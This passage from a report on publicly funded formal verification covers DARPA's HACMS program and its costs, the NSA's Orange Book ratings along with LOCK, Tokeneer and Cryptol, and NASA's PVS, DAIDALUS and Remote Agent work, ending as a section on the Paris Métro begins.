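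The Phase 2 test is much better evidence, because the attackers started inside the mission computer with administrator rights and the kernel had to contain them. But six weeks without a breakout shows only that these attackers did not find one in that time. The reason to expect others to fail too is the proof of seL4's isolation, which holds only if its assumptions do. The test was still useful because it could have exposed a false assumption in the proof or a mistake in how the engineers configured the kernel.

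Most of the published detail concerns the two aircraft. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2017) lists penetration tests on the program's vehicles among its fiscal year 2016 achievements and calls the approach effective, but gives no separate results for the car or the ground vehicle.

Some of the proofs took longer than DARPA had hoped. In its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (April 2013), DARPA planned to verify the full functional correctness of a core operating system in fiscal 2013. In March 2014, it reported that its teams had done this for "portions of" one, and it scheduled an extended version for fiscal 2015.

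HACMS offers little support for DARPA's further argument that formal methods shorten development. The Little Bird flew ahead of the program's own schedule, but Fisher and colleagues do not compare its development time with that of a conventional project.

### What HACMS cost

DARPA's budget documents give a figure for HACMS for each fiscal year, which begins the previous October. The first figure, $8.25 million for 2012, appeared in DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2012), which also gives the program's earlier name, Assured Mobile Platform. The last figure, for 2017, comes from the February 2018 edition of the same exhibit. The table compares an earlier plan for each year with the latest available figure.

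| Fiscal year | Earlier plan ($ million) | Latest figure ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 8.25 | 8.25 |
| 2013 | 17.00 | 16.06 |
| 2014 | 23.12 | 23.89 |
| 2015 | 29.00 | 24.00 (still a plan) |
| 2016 | 34.50 | 20.48 |
| 2017 | 12.97 | 10.30 |
| Total | | 102.98 |

The total is therefore about $103 million. The 2015 figure of $24 million is somewhat uncertain because DARPA published it partway through that year. If the final amount fell short by the same proportion as in 2017, the total would be about $98 million. These figures exclude a program for finding hidden malicious functions in commercial devices, which DARPA had split off from HACMS by April 2013.

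The largest cut came in 2016. In February 2015 DARPA requested $34.5 million for that year, its highest request for HACMS, but the program received about 40 percent less. The budget documents include no reason for the cut. That year was at or near the start of Phase 3, when the researchers were beginning to work with possible military users.

The Air Team's project, SMACCM, received $18 million of the total, or about a sixth. At the labor rates implied by the seL4 cost estimates, that would pay for 74 to 129 person-years of work, compared with 22.7 for the original kernel, its proof and the tools. American contractors may well cost more, which would reduce the number of person-years. HACMS cost 17 to 33 times as much as the first seL4 proof, depending on which estimate of the proof's cost is right. Putting verified software into vehicles and testing it therefore cost far more than producing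 seL4, the kernel at the center of the most demanding test.

### From HACMS to PROVERS

During Phase 3, the researchers carried out transition studies with several military programs, covering small ground robots, kits that make transport vehicles drive themselves, control panels for ship machinery, networked weapons and satellites. Each study produced a report on which HACMS tools could help. Some also included a trial on part of the system, in which the tool developers often worked with the military program's engineers.

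In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2018, Congress called for a study of HACMS technology. Fisher and colleagues had hoped for military contracts that require proofs of correctness, but a study does not oblige anyone to buy the technology.

DARPA followed HACMS with Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE), a research program it described as building on HACMS technology. HACMS researchers had mostly started with a known vehicle and a known list of weaknesses. CASE was meant to help engineers work out security requirements before designing a system, then check the design against them. It also covered tools for adapting old software to meet such requirements. The program had $17 million for fiscal 2018, and DARPA requested $21.4 million for 2019.

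The first plan for CASE, in May 2017, included open-source network software that would be provably secure and maintainable. By February 2018, DARPA's published plans for the program no longer included this software. The agency may have moved the work elsewhere or shortened the list. This was the part of the plan closest to what HACMS had left undone, because other people could have kept using and maintaining the software.

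SafeDocs, another DARPA program of the period, addressed weaknesses in the code that opens electronic documents such as PDF files. Attackers can hide malicious instructions in a malformed file, and the code that reads it may be too permissive to reject it. SafeDocs researchers worked on precise definitions of file formats and on safer code for reading them. Like the quadcopter's software, this code has to recognize exactly which inputs are valid and refuse the rest.

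PROVERS, the latest program in the series, addresses the shortage of experts, one of the main difficulties in verification. It aims to build proof tools into normal software development so that engineers without special training can keep proofs up to date as the code changes. DARPA turned to this problem only after HACMS had shown that verified software could fly. The agency's transition work with the Air Force has continued up to 2026, about nine years after HACMS ended.

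### How much reached the field

There is little public evidence that the armed forces adopted HACMS software for routine use. The Little Bird was a test aircraft, and the transition studies ended in reports and trials. For fiscal 2016, DARPA claimed an effective cyber-retrofit of several vehicles, including a military helicopter and a military transport vehicle, but it listed this as a research achievement and named no unit using the software in service.

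DARPA did report handovers to the military and industry from other programs. The same document records that CRASH, a program on designing secure computers from scratch, had passed protective code for embedded devices to the Air Force and the Navy, and security features to a commercial processor designer. According to DARPA, a cloud security program had also put a small kernel into commercial products by 2014. The published HACMS achievements for 2012 to 2014 and for 2016 are designs, tools, proofs and demonstrations, and include no comparable handover.

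This probably understates the program's influence. Military adoption is slow and sometimes secret, and the published achievements leave out 2015 and 2017. The SMACCMCopter's code is open source, so others could use it without telling DARPA. HACMS also helped pay for improvements to seL4, which now runs in commercial and military products. Even allowing for this, there is much stronger evidence that the program produced a convincing demonstration and better tools than that it made soldiers' equipment safer.

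### What a short program depends on

DARPA's way of working suited this task. It gave a kernel team, a software company, an avionics company, a university and an aircraft manufacturer a common customer, without which they would have had little reason to combine their work. HACMS also gave academic researchers a helicopter to test their ideas on, which they seldom get. A Red Team judged the results on a date set in advance, whereas academic researchers usually decide for themselves when a result is good enough. To meet the 18-month deadlines, the researchers protected the most important code first and left the camera application unverified.

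HACMS built on slower work that others had already done. Fisher and colleagues write that the existence of seL4 and CompCert was crucial to DARPA's decision to fund HACMS because it gave the agency some confidence that the program would succeed. The first seL4 proof alone took about five years, longer than all three phases of HACMS together. For most of that time, the seL4 team had no verified kernel for a Red Team to attack.

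A mission program could perhaps have produced seL4 if its manager had accepted parts of a proof as milestones. DARPA did pay for more basic verification work. In 2012 it planned for CRASH to deliver a formally verified operating-system kernel the following year, and CRASH researchers had already built a system for such proofs. HACMS therefore doesn't show that defense agencies can only use what civilian institutes have finished. But its key kernel, seL4, came from an Australian laboratory with block funding, and DARPA decided to spend $103 million on HACMS only after someone else had taken the greatest risk.

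HACMS therefore only partly supports the claim that landmark verification needed patient public money. The money was public, and no company had offered to pay for the experiment. But a four-and-a-half-year program with hard deadlines produced a landmark result, so patient funding was not necessary at every stage. It was necessary, or at least helpful, for the kernel, which, unlike a vehicle, could not be shown to work in stages.

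The deadlines were less helpful after the demonstration. Proofs need maintenance, but the programs that follow HACMS have different goals and must select their teams again. The seL4 proof for 64-bit x86 processors was still unfinished when HACMS ended, and CASE funding began only in October 2017, some months later. The seL4 group at Data61 suffered its first heavy staff losses around the time of that gap, although decisions by its Australian managers were also to blame.

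DARPA still pays for some of this work when it fits a new research goal. Its PROVERS program, for example, funds work on the MCS version of seL4, and the researchers can count on that support for as long as the program runs.

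## The US National Security Agency: security ratings and commissioned proofs

The National Security Agency (NSA) protects the US government's communications as well as breaking foreign codes. It therefore always needs secure computers, while DARPA's programs end after a few years. In the 1980s the NSA began rating the security of commercial operating systems and reserved the top rating for products with a proof. It also paid directly for proofs and proof tools. Much of its spending is secret, so this section gives figures for only a few of the costs.

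### From building secure systems to rating them

The military became concerned about computer security in the 1960s, when several people could first use one machine at the same time and some of them had no clearance for the others' files. In 1967 Bernard Peters of the NSA told a conference that a properly designed operating system would probably cost no more than 10 percent extra. In 1972 an Air Force panel estimated that the lack of such systems wasted $100 million a year, and proposed an $8 million research program (MacKenzie and Pottinger, *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, 1997).

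At first, government agencies paid contractors to build prototypes. The NSA funded work on a "Provably Secure Operating System" at SRI, a Californian research institute, but did not let computer-security researchers name the agency as the source of their grants. The Air Force's largest project collapsed in 1976. According to *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015), the project never had full support because some senior officials believed industry would solve any problem worth solving.

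Stephen Walker, a Pentagon official, then changed the plan so that manufacturers would build secure products for general sale and a government center would judge them. Walker wanted to put the center under the Commerce Department, but the NSA's director objected, and it opened inside the NSA in 1981.

### What class A1 required

The center published its criteria, known as the Orange Book, in 1983. The ratings ran from D, for products with little or no protection, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. The B and A ratings were for machines that hold data at several levels of secrecy. On such a machine, a program running at the secret level may read unclassified files but not write to them. Otherwise, malicious software run by a cleared user could copy secrets into files that anyone could read.

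These rules do not stop every leak. Suppose a top-secret program and an uncleared one can both open the same unclassified file, and the system blocks writes to a file while another program is reading it. The top-secret program can then send a secret one bit at a time by either reading the file or leaving it alone. The uncleared program receives each bit by checking whether it can write to the file. Makers seeking an A1 rating had to analyze their designs for covert channels like this one.

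For A1, the maker also had to write a formal model of the security rules and a formal specification of the design, then use a center-endorsed tool to show that the two were consistent. A1 did not require proof that the code matched the design. Early drafts included a higher class, A2, that required proof down to the source code, but the center dropped it because the work was too slow. There were probably fewer than 200 trained specialists. On one project of about 4,000 lines, such specialists each verified two to six lines of code a day. At that rate, a kernel of 10,000 lines would have taken 7 to 20 person-years.

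Robert Boyer and J Moore, who built theorem provers, called proofs that stop at the design a "travesty of mathematical proof". Peter Neumann of SRI defended such proofs, arguing that proofs about code are irrelevant if the specification is wrong, and that a vendor would be three or four versions ahead by the time anyone finished proving the code. The history of seL4 supports both sides, since its team proved the code correct but has had to repair the proofs ever since.

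The center's support for proof tools had drawbacks too. Once the center endorsed a tool, the developers had to convert it to run on Multics, a mainframe operating system, just as users were moving to smaller machines. The tool also became subject to export controls. Walker complained that this used up everyone's energy without advancing the technology.

### Digital's VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment, then one of the largest American computer makers, began working toward an A1 rating in 1981. Its VAX security kernel could run several operating systems at once on one machine, each at its own level of secrecy. A prototype was working by 1984, but full testing at outside sites began only in late 1989. By then the kernel had grown to almost 50,000 executable statements. The team had not finished its formal specification but was still confident that the kernel could earn an A1 rating.

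Digital canceled the kernel in 1990. Steven Lipner, the manager responsible, said the market was too small and that canceling was better than supporting an unprofitable product. Export controls on systems rated B3 or A1 would probably have blocked many sales, even to close NATO allies. By then the kernel's hardware was slow and expensive compared with Digital's newest machines. To save time, the team had left out support for Ethernet, the standard office network, and potential customers complained. Many users had also moved from shared machines to individual workstations. Digital had plans to deal with these problems but did not expect sales to repay the cost.

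Some of Lipner's colleagues thought there were enough potential users, and Lipner was defending his own decision. A late product without networking might also have failed even if buyers badly wanted verified security, so the VAX kernel alone can't show whether an A1 rating creates a market.

### Whether a rating creates a market

Honeywell's SCOMP is a better test because it received an A1 rating and went on sale. The company sold fewer than 30 and never broke even. When Honeywell planned a version for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 percent over a B3 rating. Honeywell decided to aim for B3 and do no more formal work.

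MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle in which proof and evaluation took so long that a secure product was expensive and out of date when it went on sale. Buyers chose cheaper products, and the smaller market raised the price of secure ones further. Government buyers contributed to this. A participant recalled that their requests for bids implied strong security requirements, which they later waived or watered down.

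Lipner counts 76 completed evaluations from 1984 to 1998, some of them for new versions of the same product. Only four were at A1, and 32 were at C2, which required no proof. Most of the C2 evaluations came after a 1987 policy that told agencies handling national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". The government could therefore create a market by telling its agencies what to buy, at least for features that manufacturers could add to their ordinary products. A1 needed a separate product, and no comparable policy told agencies to buy one.

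The rating attracted private money at first, which shows that public rules can persuade a company to start verification work. Digital worked on its kernel for about eight years because it expected government demand, but it had no reason to continue without sales.

### LOCK: the cost of a design proof

The NSA's center also funded an operating system of its own, LOCK, which was meant to meet or exceed the A1 rating. Honeywell won the contract in 1987 and two years later spun off the team as a company called Secure Computing. The work cost about $23 million up to 1992. In *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System*, Smith (2001) used the project's audited time records to calculate the cost of the proofs.

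Formal specification and proof for LOCK took 37,581 hours, or about 20 person-years, and added 58 percent to the cost of developing its security-critical software. Peters had hoped for 10 percent, though he was thinking of good design rather than proof. The seL4 team later spent nearly the same amount of time on its models, proofs and tools. Its proof covered the code itself, but for a much smaller system, while LOCK's covered only the design of about 116,000 lines of security-critical code.

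The formal work uncovered 68 percent of the flaws found in LOCK's critical security mechanisms. But in a later product based on LOCK, only 14 percent of all the flaws detected were the kind formal methods could find. The formal model covered secrecy, but customers also needed the system to be fast and reliable.

LOCK never completed its A1 evaluation because Secure Computing, a new and struggling company, could not risk the expense. The company gave the specifications and proofs to its customers instead. After another $9 million of development, LOCK became the Standard Mail Guard, which controls email between military networks at different levels of secrecy and went into service in 1994. The military sites that installed the Guard accepted the proofs and outside testing without an A1 rating. LOCK's design also became the basis for a commercial firewall.

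### The Common Criteria

In the late 1990s the Common Criteria, an international scheme, replaced the Orange Book. It has seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7, and formal methods are used at the top. Under the Orange Book, a product needed elaborate security features to qualify for the highest assurance. The Common Criteria separated assurance from features, so a simple device could also earn a high level.

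Evaluation at high levels was still expensive, and faith in the scheme declined. Lipner reports that evaluated products withstood attacks no better than others. Few of those products came with a proof, so the finding is little evidence for or against verification, but it weakened the case for expensive evaluation of any kind. In 2014 the US branch of the scheme, which the NSA runs, announced that broad evaluation of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify its cost. It switched to narrow tests of particular features, which give manufacturers no credit for a proof.

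### Tokeneer

Before that retreat, the NSA paid for an experiment to find out whether high assurance had to be so expensive. It hired Praxis, a British company, to rebuild part of Tokeneer, a research system that controls entry to a secure room. The software checks a visitor's smartcard and fingerprint to determine whether to unlock the door. The target was EAL5, and the agency wanted to measure productivity and errors under controlled conditions.

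*Engineering the Tokeneer Enclave Protection Software* (Barnes, Chapman and colleagues, 2006) describes how the engineers wrote the specification in Z, a mathematical notation, refined it into a more detailed design, and then wrote the program in SPARK, a restricted form of the Ada programming language with its own proof tools. The core has 9,939 lines of code. Three people working part-time for a year spent 260 person-days on the whole project, or about 38 lines of the core per person-day.

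The seL4 team managed only about one and a half lines of code a day, but it proved far more about its code than Praxis did for Tokeneer. Praxis used tools to prove that the Tokeneer code has no run-time errors and satisfies certain security properties, but did not prove that the code meets its whole specification. People worked through the proofs about the specification and design by hand.

The figure of 38 lines a day also somewhat overstates Praxis's productivity. A separate company did much of the testing, so Praxis spent only 4 percent of its effort on system tests, compared with its usual 25 percent. With the usual share, the figure would be about 30. Spinellis (2008), in *A Look at Zero-Defect Code*, found that repetitive code had also inflated the line count. For example, a programmer who wanted to move the log file would have to make the same change 17 times.

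The outside testers simulated a year of use in a couple of weeks and found no errors in the core, only two omissions in the user manual. The NSA released everything to the public in October 2008, and other researchers began looking for mistakes. AdaCore's project summary, *Tokeneer*, lists four defects discovered since delivery, and a later count gives five. The later count works out to about one defect per 2,000 lines, which is very low for software that so many specialists have examined.

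Tony Hoare, a founder of program verification, called the project a milestone in bringing the technology into industry, according to Route Fifty's *NSA posts secrets to writing secure code* (2008). Praxis already used the same method for paying customers, so the NSA can't take credit for it. The agency paid for public evidence, which a private customer would have had little reason to provide. The project did not show whether the approach would work for much larger systems or for engineers outside Praxis.

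### Cryptol and the AAMP7 processor

The NSA also paid for verification tools it needed for its own work. It approves the encryption devices that protect government secrets, and the same cipher may have to run on many different chips. Standards usually describe a cipher in a mix of prose, formulas and pseudocode, which each programmer then translates by hand. Around 2000, Galois began developing a language for the agency called Cryptol, in which an engineer writes the cipher once as a precise mathematical definition that a computer can also run.

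The definition then serves as the specification for every other version. A common cipher takes a 128-bit key and a 128-bit block of data, so there are 2²⁵⁶ possible inputs, far too many to test. A tool translates the definition and the programmer's code into formulas, and an automatic solver searches for an input on which they differ. If the solver proves that none exists, the code is correct for every key and block. Galois released Cryptol as open-source software in 2014, which let companies use a tool that the NSA had largely paid for.

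The AAMP7, a processor from Rockwell Collins, keeps programs separate without relying on an operating system. Its microcode, the lowest layer of instructions inside the chip, gives each program a fixed share of time and memory. Company engineers and an NSA specialist defined separation precisely. Their definition applies to every region of memory and every pair of machine states in which the same program is running. If the two states agree on the region and on everything the program may legitimately use to change it, they must still agree on the region after the next step, so nothing else in the machine can influence it.

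Rockwell Collins proved this for a detailed model of the microcode using ACL2, a theorem prover that Moore helped write. Reviewers then compared the model with the microcode line by line. This brought the proof much closer to the running system than A1 had required, though the match between model and microcode still depended on human inspection. In 2005 the NSA certified the chip to process unclassified and top-secret data at the same time.

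Rockwell Collins had a clearer market than Digital. Makers of military equipment could use one certified chip in place of several, and the NSA, which judged the proof, also approved such equipment. How the company and the agency divided the cost is not public, and neither is the agency's total spending on Cryptol.

### The NSA's role in 2026

The agency now supports much of its verification research openly. It sponsors a yearly conference on high-confidence software, where government, university and company researchers present verification work. Its Science of Security program funded small research groups at universities for about a decade, then replaced them with "virtual institutes", one of which studies trusted systems. In *A Letter from Sir Tony Hoare*, written to the NSA's research magazine, Hoare credited verification's move into engineering practice to powerful tools that hide most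 of the theory from users.

Other agencies, including DARPA and Britain's NCSC, now fund some of the work that A1 was meant to encourage. AI has also eased the shortage of specialists that kept code proofs out of the Orange Book. Proofs that took less work would have helped Digital finish sooner, but Honeywell's marketing staff found few customers who wanted A1 even when the proof already existed.

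## NASA's formal methods groups at Langley, Ames and JPL

DARPA and the NSA mostly hired other organizations to do verification. NASA did this too, but it also kept its own small research groups at Langley Research Center in Virginia, and at Ames Research Center and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California. Some researchers stayed far longer than a grant or mission program lasts. Ricky Butler, for example, was publishing on hardware proofs at Langley in 1988 and still worked there in 2009.

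### Langley's reason for wanting proofs

Langley first attempted formal verification in the late 1970s, when researchers tried to verify the operating system of SIFT, a flight computer meant to keep working when some of its processors break down. According to *Formal Methods at NASA Langley* (2002), the project did not meet its main objective.

The center had a strong reason to try again. *NASA Langley's Research and Technology-Transfer Program in Formal Methods* (Butler, Carreño and colleagues, 2002) explains it with a calculation. If a flight computer may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a one-hour flight, engineers would have to run it for more than a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to measure that rate by testing.

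Some engineers hoped to avoid this by having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. If each version failed independently once in 10,000 hours, two particular versions would fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. But in several experiments, separately written versions did not fail independently. Measuring how often they fail together would take as long as the original test. Langley's researchers concluded that confidence in such a computer had to come mainly from reasoning about its design.

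Few people did this work. *NASA Langley Research and Technology-Transfer Program in Formal Methods*, an earlier overview, lists five civil servants, plus contractors from three outside organizations. The 2002 overview has ten authors, three of them from a research institute at Langley. Four NASA programs funded the research at that time, two of them run by Ames. Butler and colleagues do not give the total funding. The civil servants had steady jobs but had to get project money from programs with other goals, such as aviation safety or air traffic. This arrangement was less secure than block funding, although losing one program would not have closed the group.

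### Ten years of paying for PVS

Much of the outside money went to SRI for PVS, the proof assistant that Langley used most. By 2002 Langley had funded improvements to PVS for a decade, including new kinds of data types, a notation for tables and a way to run a specification like a program, so that engineers could try it on examples before proving anything. A three-year contract also paid SRI to make PVS's automatic solvers available to other tools.

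Langley's own staff filled gaps that contractors left. Proofs about aircraft involve a lot of algebra, which PVS handled badly. NASA asked the PVS developers to fix this, but their method only partly worked. Ben Di Vito, a Langley civil servant, then wrote a set of commands that let users rearrange formulas much as they would in high-school algebra. The group also built libraries of proved facts about trigonometry, calculus and graphs, and every two or three years it taught PVS to a class of 12 to 16 engineers.

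A company with one product to verify would have had little reason to pay for a trigonometry library or for the seL4 team's tools. Butler and colleagues say NASA's program drove the development of PVS. They were judging their own work, but a decade of contracts supports their claim. NASA has continued to fund research on PVS, and the Langley group maintains the library with other users.

### Proofs for flight computers

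After SIFT, Langley returned to computers that keep working when some of their parts fail. Its Reliable Computing Platform ran the same control program on several processors and took a majority vote on the results. By the main theorem, if most of the processors are working in each short period of operation, the group computes exactly what a single processor would compute if it never failed.

Voting works only if the processors vote at about the same time, so their clocks must closely agree. The researchers stated this requirement as |Cp(t) − Cq(t)| < δ for every pair of working processors p and q, where Cp(t) is the reading of p's clock at time t and δ is the largest difference the design tolerates. SRI proved that a synchronization algorithm meets this requirement as long as enough clocks work.

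The processors must also start from the same data. A broken sensor link might send different altitudes to two working processors, which would cause them to disagree. Algorithms for "Byzantine agreement" prevent this by making the processors exchange what they received until all the working ones agree on one value. Langley's contractors proved several of these algorithms correct. SRI also found flaws in an algorithm published by Allied Signal and worked with the company on a better one.

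The theory was slow to become a product. In 2002 its successor at Langley, a fault-tolerant computer called SPIDER, was still a laboratory prototype made of programmable chips and eight ordinary PCs.

Work on companies' own designs had more immediate effects. *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods* describes a project, begun in 1993, in which Langley funded SRI to apply PVS with Rockwell Collins to the AAMP5, a processor with about 500,000 transistors. The researchers found two microcode errors just by writing the specification. Rockwell Collins also planted two errors to test the method, and SRI found both while proving a sample of the instructions correct. In 1996 the company hired a full-time specialist to bring formal methods into its product lines. That experience probably helped with the AAMP7 proof that the NSA later certified, although Rockwell Collins used a different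 prover for it.

Verification also revealed unknown errors in a circuit from the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory, which built fault-tolerant computers for NASA and the Army. The finished chip was the laboratory's first to work perfectly on the first attempt, and Draper partly credited its design tools.

Verification can fall behind product development, as it did with Honeywell's DEOS, an operating system for cockpit computers. Researchers checked an early version with a model checker, a tool that explores every state a design can reach. Honeywell then added a way for programs to use one another's spare processor time. This multiplied the number of states so much that the method no longer worked, and the researchers had to look for a new one.

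### Keeping unmanned aircraft apart

By 2002 Langley had used PVS to verify one algorithm for predicting conflicts between aircraft and another for resolving them. Remote pilots of drones can't look out of a cockpit for other aircraft, so they depend on software to do this. DAIDALUS, a later software library, warns them about nearby traffic and shows them which maneuvers would keep them clear of it. Its funding came through two NASA projects, one on bringing unmanned aircraft into national airspace and one on safe autonomous systems (Muñoz, *DAIDALUS*, 2016).

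The software needs an exact definition of "too close". NASA's *Detect and Avoid Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems (DAIDALUS)* explains that two aircraft are "well clear" while certain distances and times, calculated from their relative motion, stay outside set thresholds. Langley's researchers proposed several properties that any sensible definition should have. One is local convexity, which means that two aircraft flying straight at constant speed have at most one unbroken stretch of time when they are not well clear.

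The proof is short under a simplified definition that uses only distances, in which the aircraft are too close when their horizontal distance is below D and their height difference is below H.

1. Because neither aircraft maneuvers, the horizontal position of one relative to the other at time t is s + tv, where s is the starting position and v is the relative velocity.
2. The square of the horizontal distance is therefore |s|² + 2t(s·v) + t²|v|². If v is not zero, the graph of this formula is a U-shaped curve, which lies below D² during one stretch of time or never. If v is zero, the distance never changes, so the aircraft are within D always or never.
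3. The difference in height changes at a constant rate, so it too is below H during one stretch, always or never.
4. The aircraft are too close only while both conditions hold. Two unbroken stretches of time can overlap in one unbroken stretch at most, which proves the property.

For example, suppose another aircraft at the same height is 10 km ahead and 1 km to the side, and the gap ahead closes at 0.2 km per second. If D is 1.25 km, the aircraft are too close from 46.25 to 53.75 seconds and closest at 50 seconds.

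Another required property, convergence, is easier to violate. If two aircraft lose well-clear status, the period without it must include the moment when they are closest. Suppose an alert depends only on time and is active when the distance between the aircraft divided by their closing speed is under 20 seconds. In the same example, the alert would start at about 31.3 seconds and stop at about 48.7. As the aircraft draw level, the distance between them hardly shrinks, so the calculated time rises sharply and the alert ends just before they are closest.

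The PVS proofs cover a family of definitions that combine distance and time, for which the algebra is harder. For a pilot, the properties mean that an alert does not vanish and come back, that it does not end before the closest approach, and that warnings become steadily more severe (NASA, 2024). An expert panel accepted the properties as necessary for any definition of well clear, and NASA says they helped the panel discard two of the three proposed definitions. The proofs therefore influenced a safety rule before manufacturers had to build anything to meet it.

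These guarantees apply to aircraft that hold their course, and an alert can still come and go if one of them turns. Real sensors also report positions with errors. *Sensor Uncertainty Mitigation and Dynamic Well Clear Volumes in DAIDALUS*, by Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle, describes later additions that deal with these errors. The proofs cover the algorithms, while manufacturers would run code in Java or C++. Muñoz and colleagues checked the code against the formal models and on difficult encounters that NASA had prepared with the US Air Force and MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

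### Ames and the deadlock in space

At Ames, the Automated Software Engineering Group worked mainly on finding errors in programs. Its best-known case involved the Remote Agent, software from Ames and JPL that used AI planning methods to run a spacecraft without step-by-step commands from the ground. The main account of this case has seven authors, five of whom worked for outside contractors or institutes.

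In the spring of 1997, about two years before the software flew, the group examined part of it with Spin, a model checker that works on a simplified model of a program. Model checking is useful for programs that run several tasks at once, because an error may occur only when the tasks take turns in one unusual order. Testers cannot easily control that order, but Spin checks every possible order.

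*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, reports that the group spent about 12 person-weeks condensing about 3,000 lines of code into a 500-line model. Checking the model took roughly another week, though each run of Spin lasted 20 seconds at most. The group found five errors, one of which only made the program less efficient. The Remote Agent's programmers said that testing would probably have missed the errors.

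One of them was in a task that watched for inconsistencies. The task checked a table, looked at a counter to see whether anything had changed in the meantime, and went to sleep if nothing had. Any change was supposed to wake it. But if a change came between checking the counter and falling asleep, the wake-up signal arrived too early, and the task went to sleep anyway and missed the problem. The group recommended preventing other tasks from running between these two steps.

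The Remote Agent took control of the Deep Space 1 spacecraft on May 17, 1999. It stopped working properly the next morning, after achieving 70 percent of its objectives. Two of its tasks were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. The cause was the same mistake as in 1997, an unprotected gap between a task checking a counter and going to sleep, but in a different part of the code. More than 300 hours of testing on JPL's flight system testbed had not revealed it. Engineers found the cause that day, and the software completed its remaining objectives later that week.

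The Ames group then tried to find the error over a weekend, without knowing what the engineers had found. Some members read the code, picked out about 700 suspicious lines and passed them to colleagues without saying where they thought the problem was. The colleagues built a model in Java and checked it with Java PathFinder, a tool the group had developed after the slow modeling work of 1997. Java PathFinder translated the model for Spin, which found the deadlock.

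The weekend exercise is weaker evidence than the 1997 result. Havelund and colleagues admit that the new error's resemblance to the earlier one helped both halves of the group narrow their search. They still had to translate the code into Java by hand, because the Remote Agent was written in Lisp.

The 1997 analysis had little chance of preventing the failure. Its purpose was to evaluate the method, and the group had neither the assignment nor the staff to check the whole program. In addition, programmers wrote the faulty code after the analysis ended. To prevent such a failure, someone has to keep verifying the software as it grows, which requires a budget within the mission as well as a research group.

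### JPL and the author of Spin

JPL is a federally funded research center, so its employees are not civil servants. From 1992 to 1996, it worked with Langley and Johnson Space Center to examine requirements for the Space Shuttle's software using formal methods. In 1993 the team formally specified how the Shuttle selects its steering jets. These requirements were already mature, but the team raised 46 issues while proving very little. In less than two person-months, it also wrote a second, more abstract specification and completed 24 proofs, raising six more issues, several of them significant.

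Gerard Holzmann, who created Spin at Bell Labs, later moved to JPL, whose formal methods group is called the Laboratory for Reliable Software. The organizers' list in the proceedings by Denney, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2009) lists him at JPL, along with Klaus Havelund, the first author of the Remote Agent study. NASA researchers had already used Spin on flight software before Holzmann moved, but a telephone company had paid for its creation, so NASA can't take credit for the tool itself. The money NASA spent at Ames went into applying Spin to a spacecraft and making it easier to use on ordinary programs.

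### Letting a proof replace tests

Before a manufacturer can sell an airliner in the United States, it must convince the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the software is safe. Developers normally follow DO-178C, a standard from the aviation body RTCA that sets objectives such as showing that code meets its detailed requirements. They usually satisfy these objectives with reviews and tests.

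For the most critical software, developers must also show that their tests exercise every part of each decision. If the software acts only when conditions A and B are both true, they need at least three tests: one with both true, one with only A true and one with only B true. Together, these tests show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. A large program contains thousands of decisions, so the testing is expensive.

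George Finelli and Di Vito of Langley were instrumental in adding formal methods to DO-178B, the previous edition of these rules, as an alternative way to comply. Developers who chose formal methods had to justify them to the regulator. According to *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, removed that burden. DO-333 explains which objectives a proof can satisfy and what evidence the developer must provide. For the absolute-value function, a proof could replace the tests with −5, 0 and 12. Developers still have to run some tests on the real computer to check the compiler and the hardware.

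Few American companies had experience using formal methods for certification, though Airbus was already using proof for some of its aircraft software. In 2012 Langley commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to produce worked examples. NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* describes the three resulting studies of a flight guidance system with two redundant channels. One used theorem proving, another used model checking and the third used abstract interpretation, a form of sound static analysis. Each study shows which certification objectives the method could satisfy and what the evidence would look like. The examples were not a complete certification effort, so they don't establish whether a regulator would have accepted the evidence or whether the proofs would have cost less than tests.

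Developers who rely on a proof tool must show that the tool can be trusted, a process called qualification. Formal tools had rarely gone through it. NASA reports that Langley, with the FAA's encouragement, paid Kestrel Technology to rehearse the process between 2014 and 2016. One of the two tools in the rehearsal was Java PathFinder from Ames.

### What reached aircraft and missions

DAIDALUS has the clearest path into use. RTCA's committee on unmanned aircraft chose it as the reference implementation for DO-365, its standard for detecting and avoiding other traffic, and NASA released the code as open source. Manufacturers can compare their own systems with it or build on it. Langley's proofs therefore influence aircraft that NASA does not build, but systems that meet the standard don't necessarily contain verified code.

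The processor work at Rockwell Collins removed errors from a commercial design, and the Shuttle work corrected requirements for a crewed vehicle. In both cases, researchers found many of the problems by writing a precise specification, before they proved anything. NASA might therefore have gained much of the benefit for less money by funding specifications alone, although planning a proof gives researchers a good reason to make a specification precise. The Remote Agent flew, but its formal analysis was only a feasibility study and played no part in approving it for flight.

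NASA's record only partly supports the claim that verification needs long-term public funding. Rockwell Collins began paying for its own specialist about three years after the AAMP5 project started, so a fairly short subsidy was enough to start private spending there. PVS, its libraries and the changes to certification rules took much longer and benefited many companies. Butler and colleagues wrote that more companies wanted to work with Langley than its small staff could handle, but interest in publicly funded help is weaker evidence than a company's willingness to pay.

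The groups' small size also makes them vulnerable when people leave. Langley's former members, as listed by NASA, include César Muñoz and Lee Pike, who are both now at Amazon Web Services, and Anthony Narkawicz, who is now at Amazon's drone delivery business. The list does not date their departures, so readers cannot tell from it whether NASA's budget and staffing changes in 2025 and 2026 played any part. The agency's wider network of formal methods researchers spans six centers, and a university organized its annual symposium in June 2025, according to the website for the 2026 symposium. But Muñoz and Narkawicz wrote much of the published work on DAIDALUS, and anyone who extends its algorithms will have to extend the proofs as well.

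## The Paris Métro and the B method: a public operator as customer

RATP, the state-owned company that runs the Paris Métro, paid for verification as a customer, whereas the American agencies mostly paid for it as research. RATP needed train-control software it could trust for decades, and it eventually helped finance the tool its suppliers used to prove that software correct.

### SACEM

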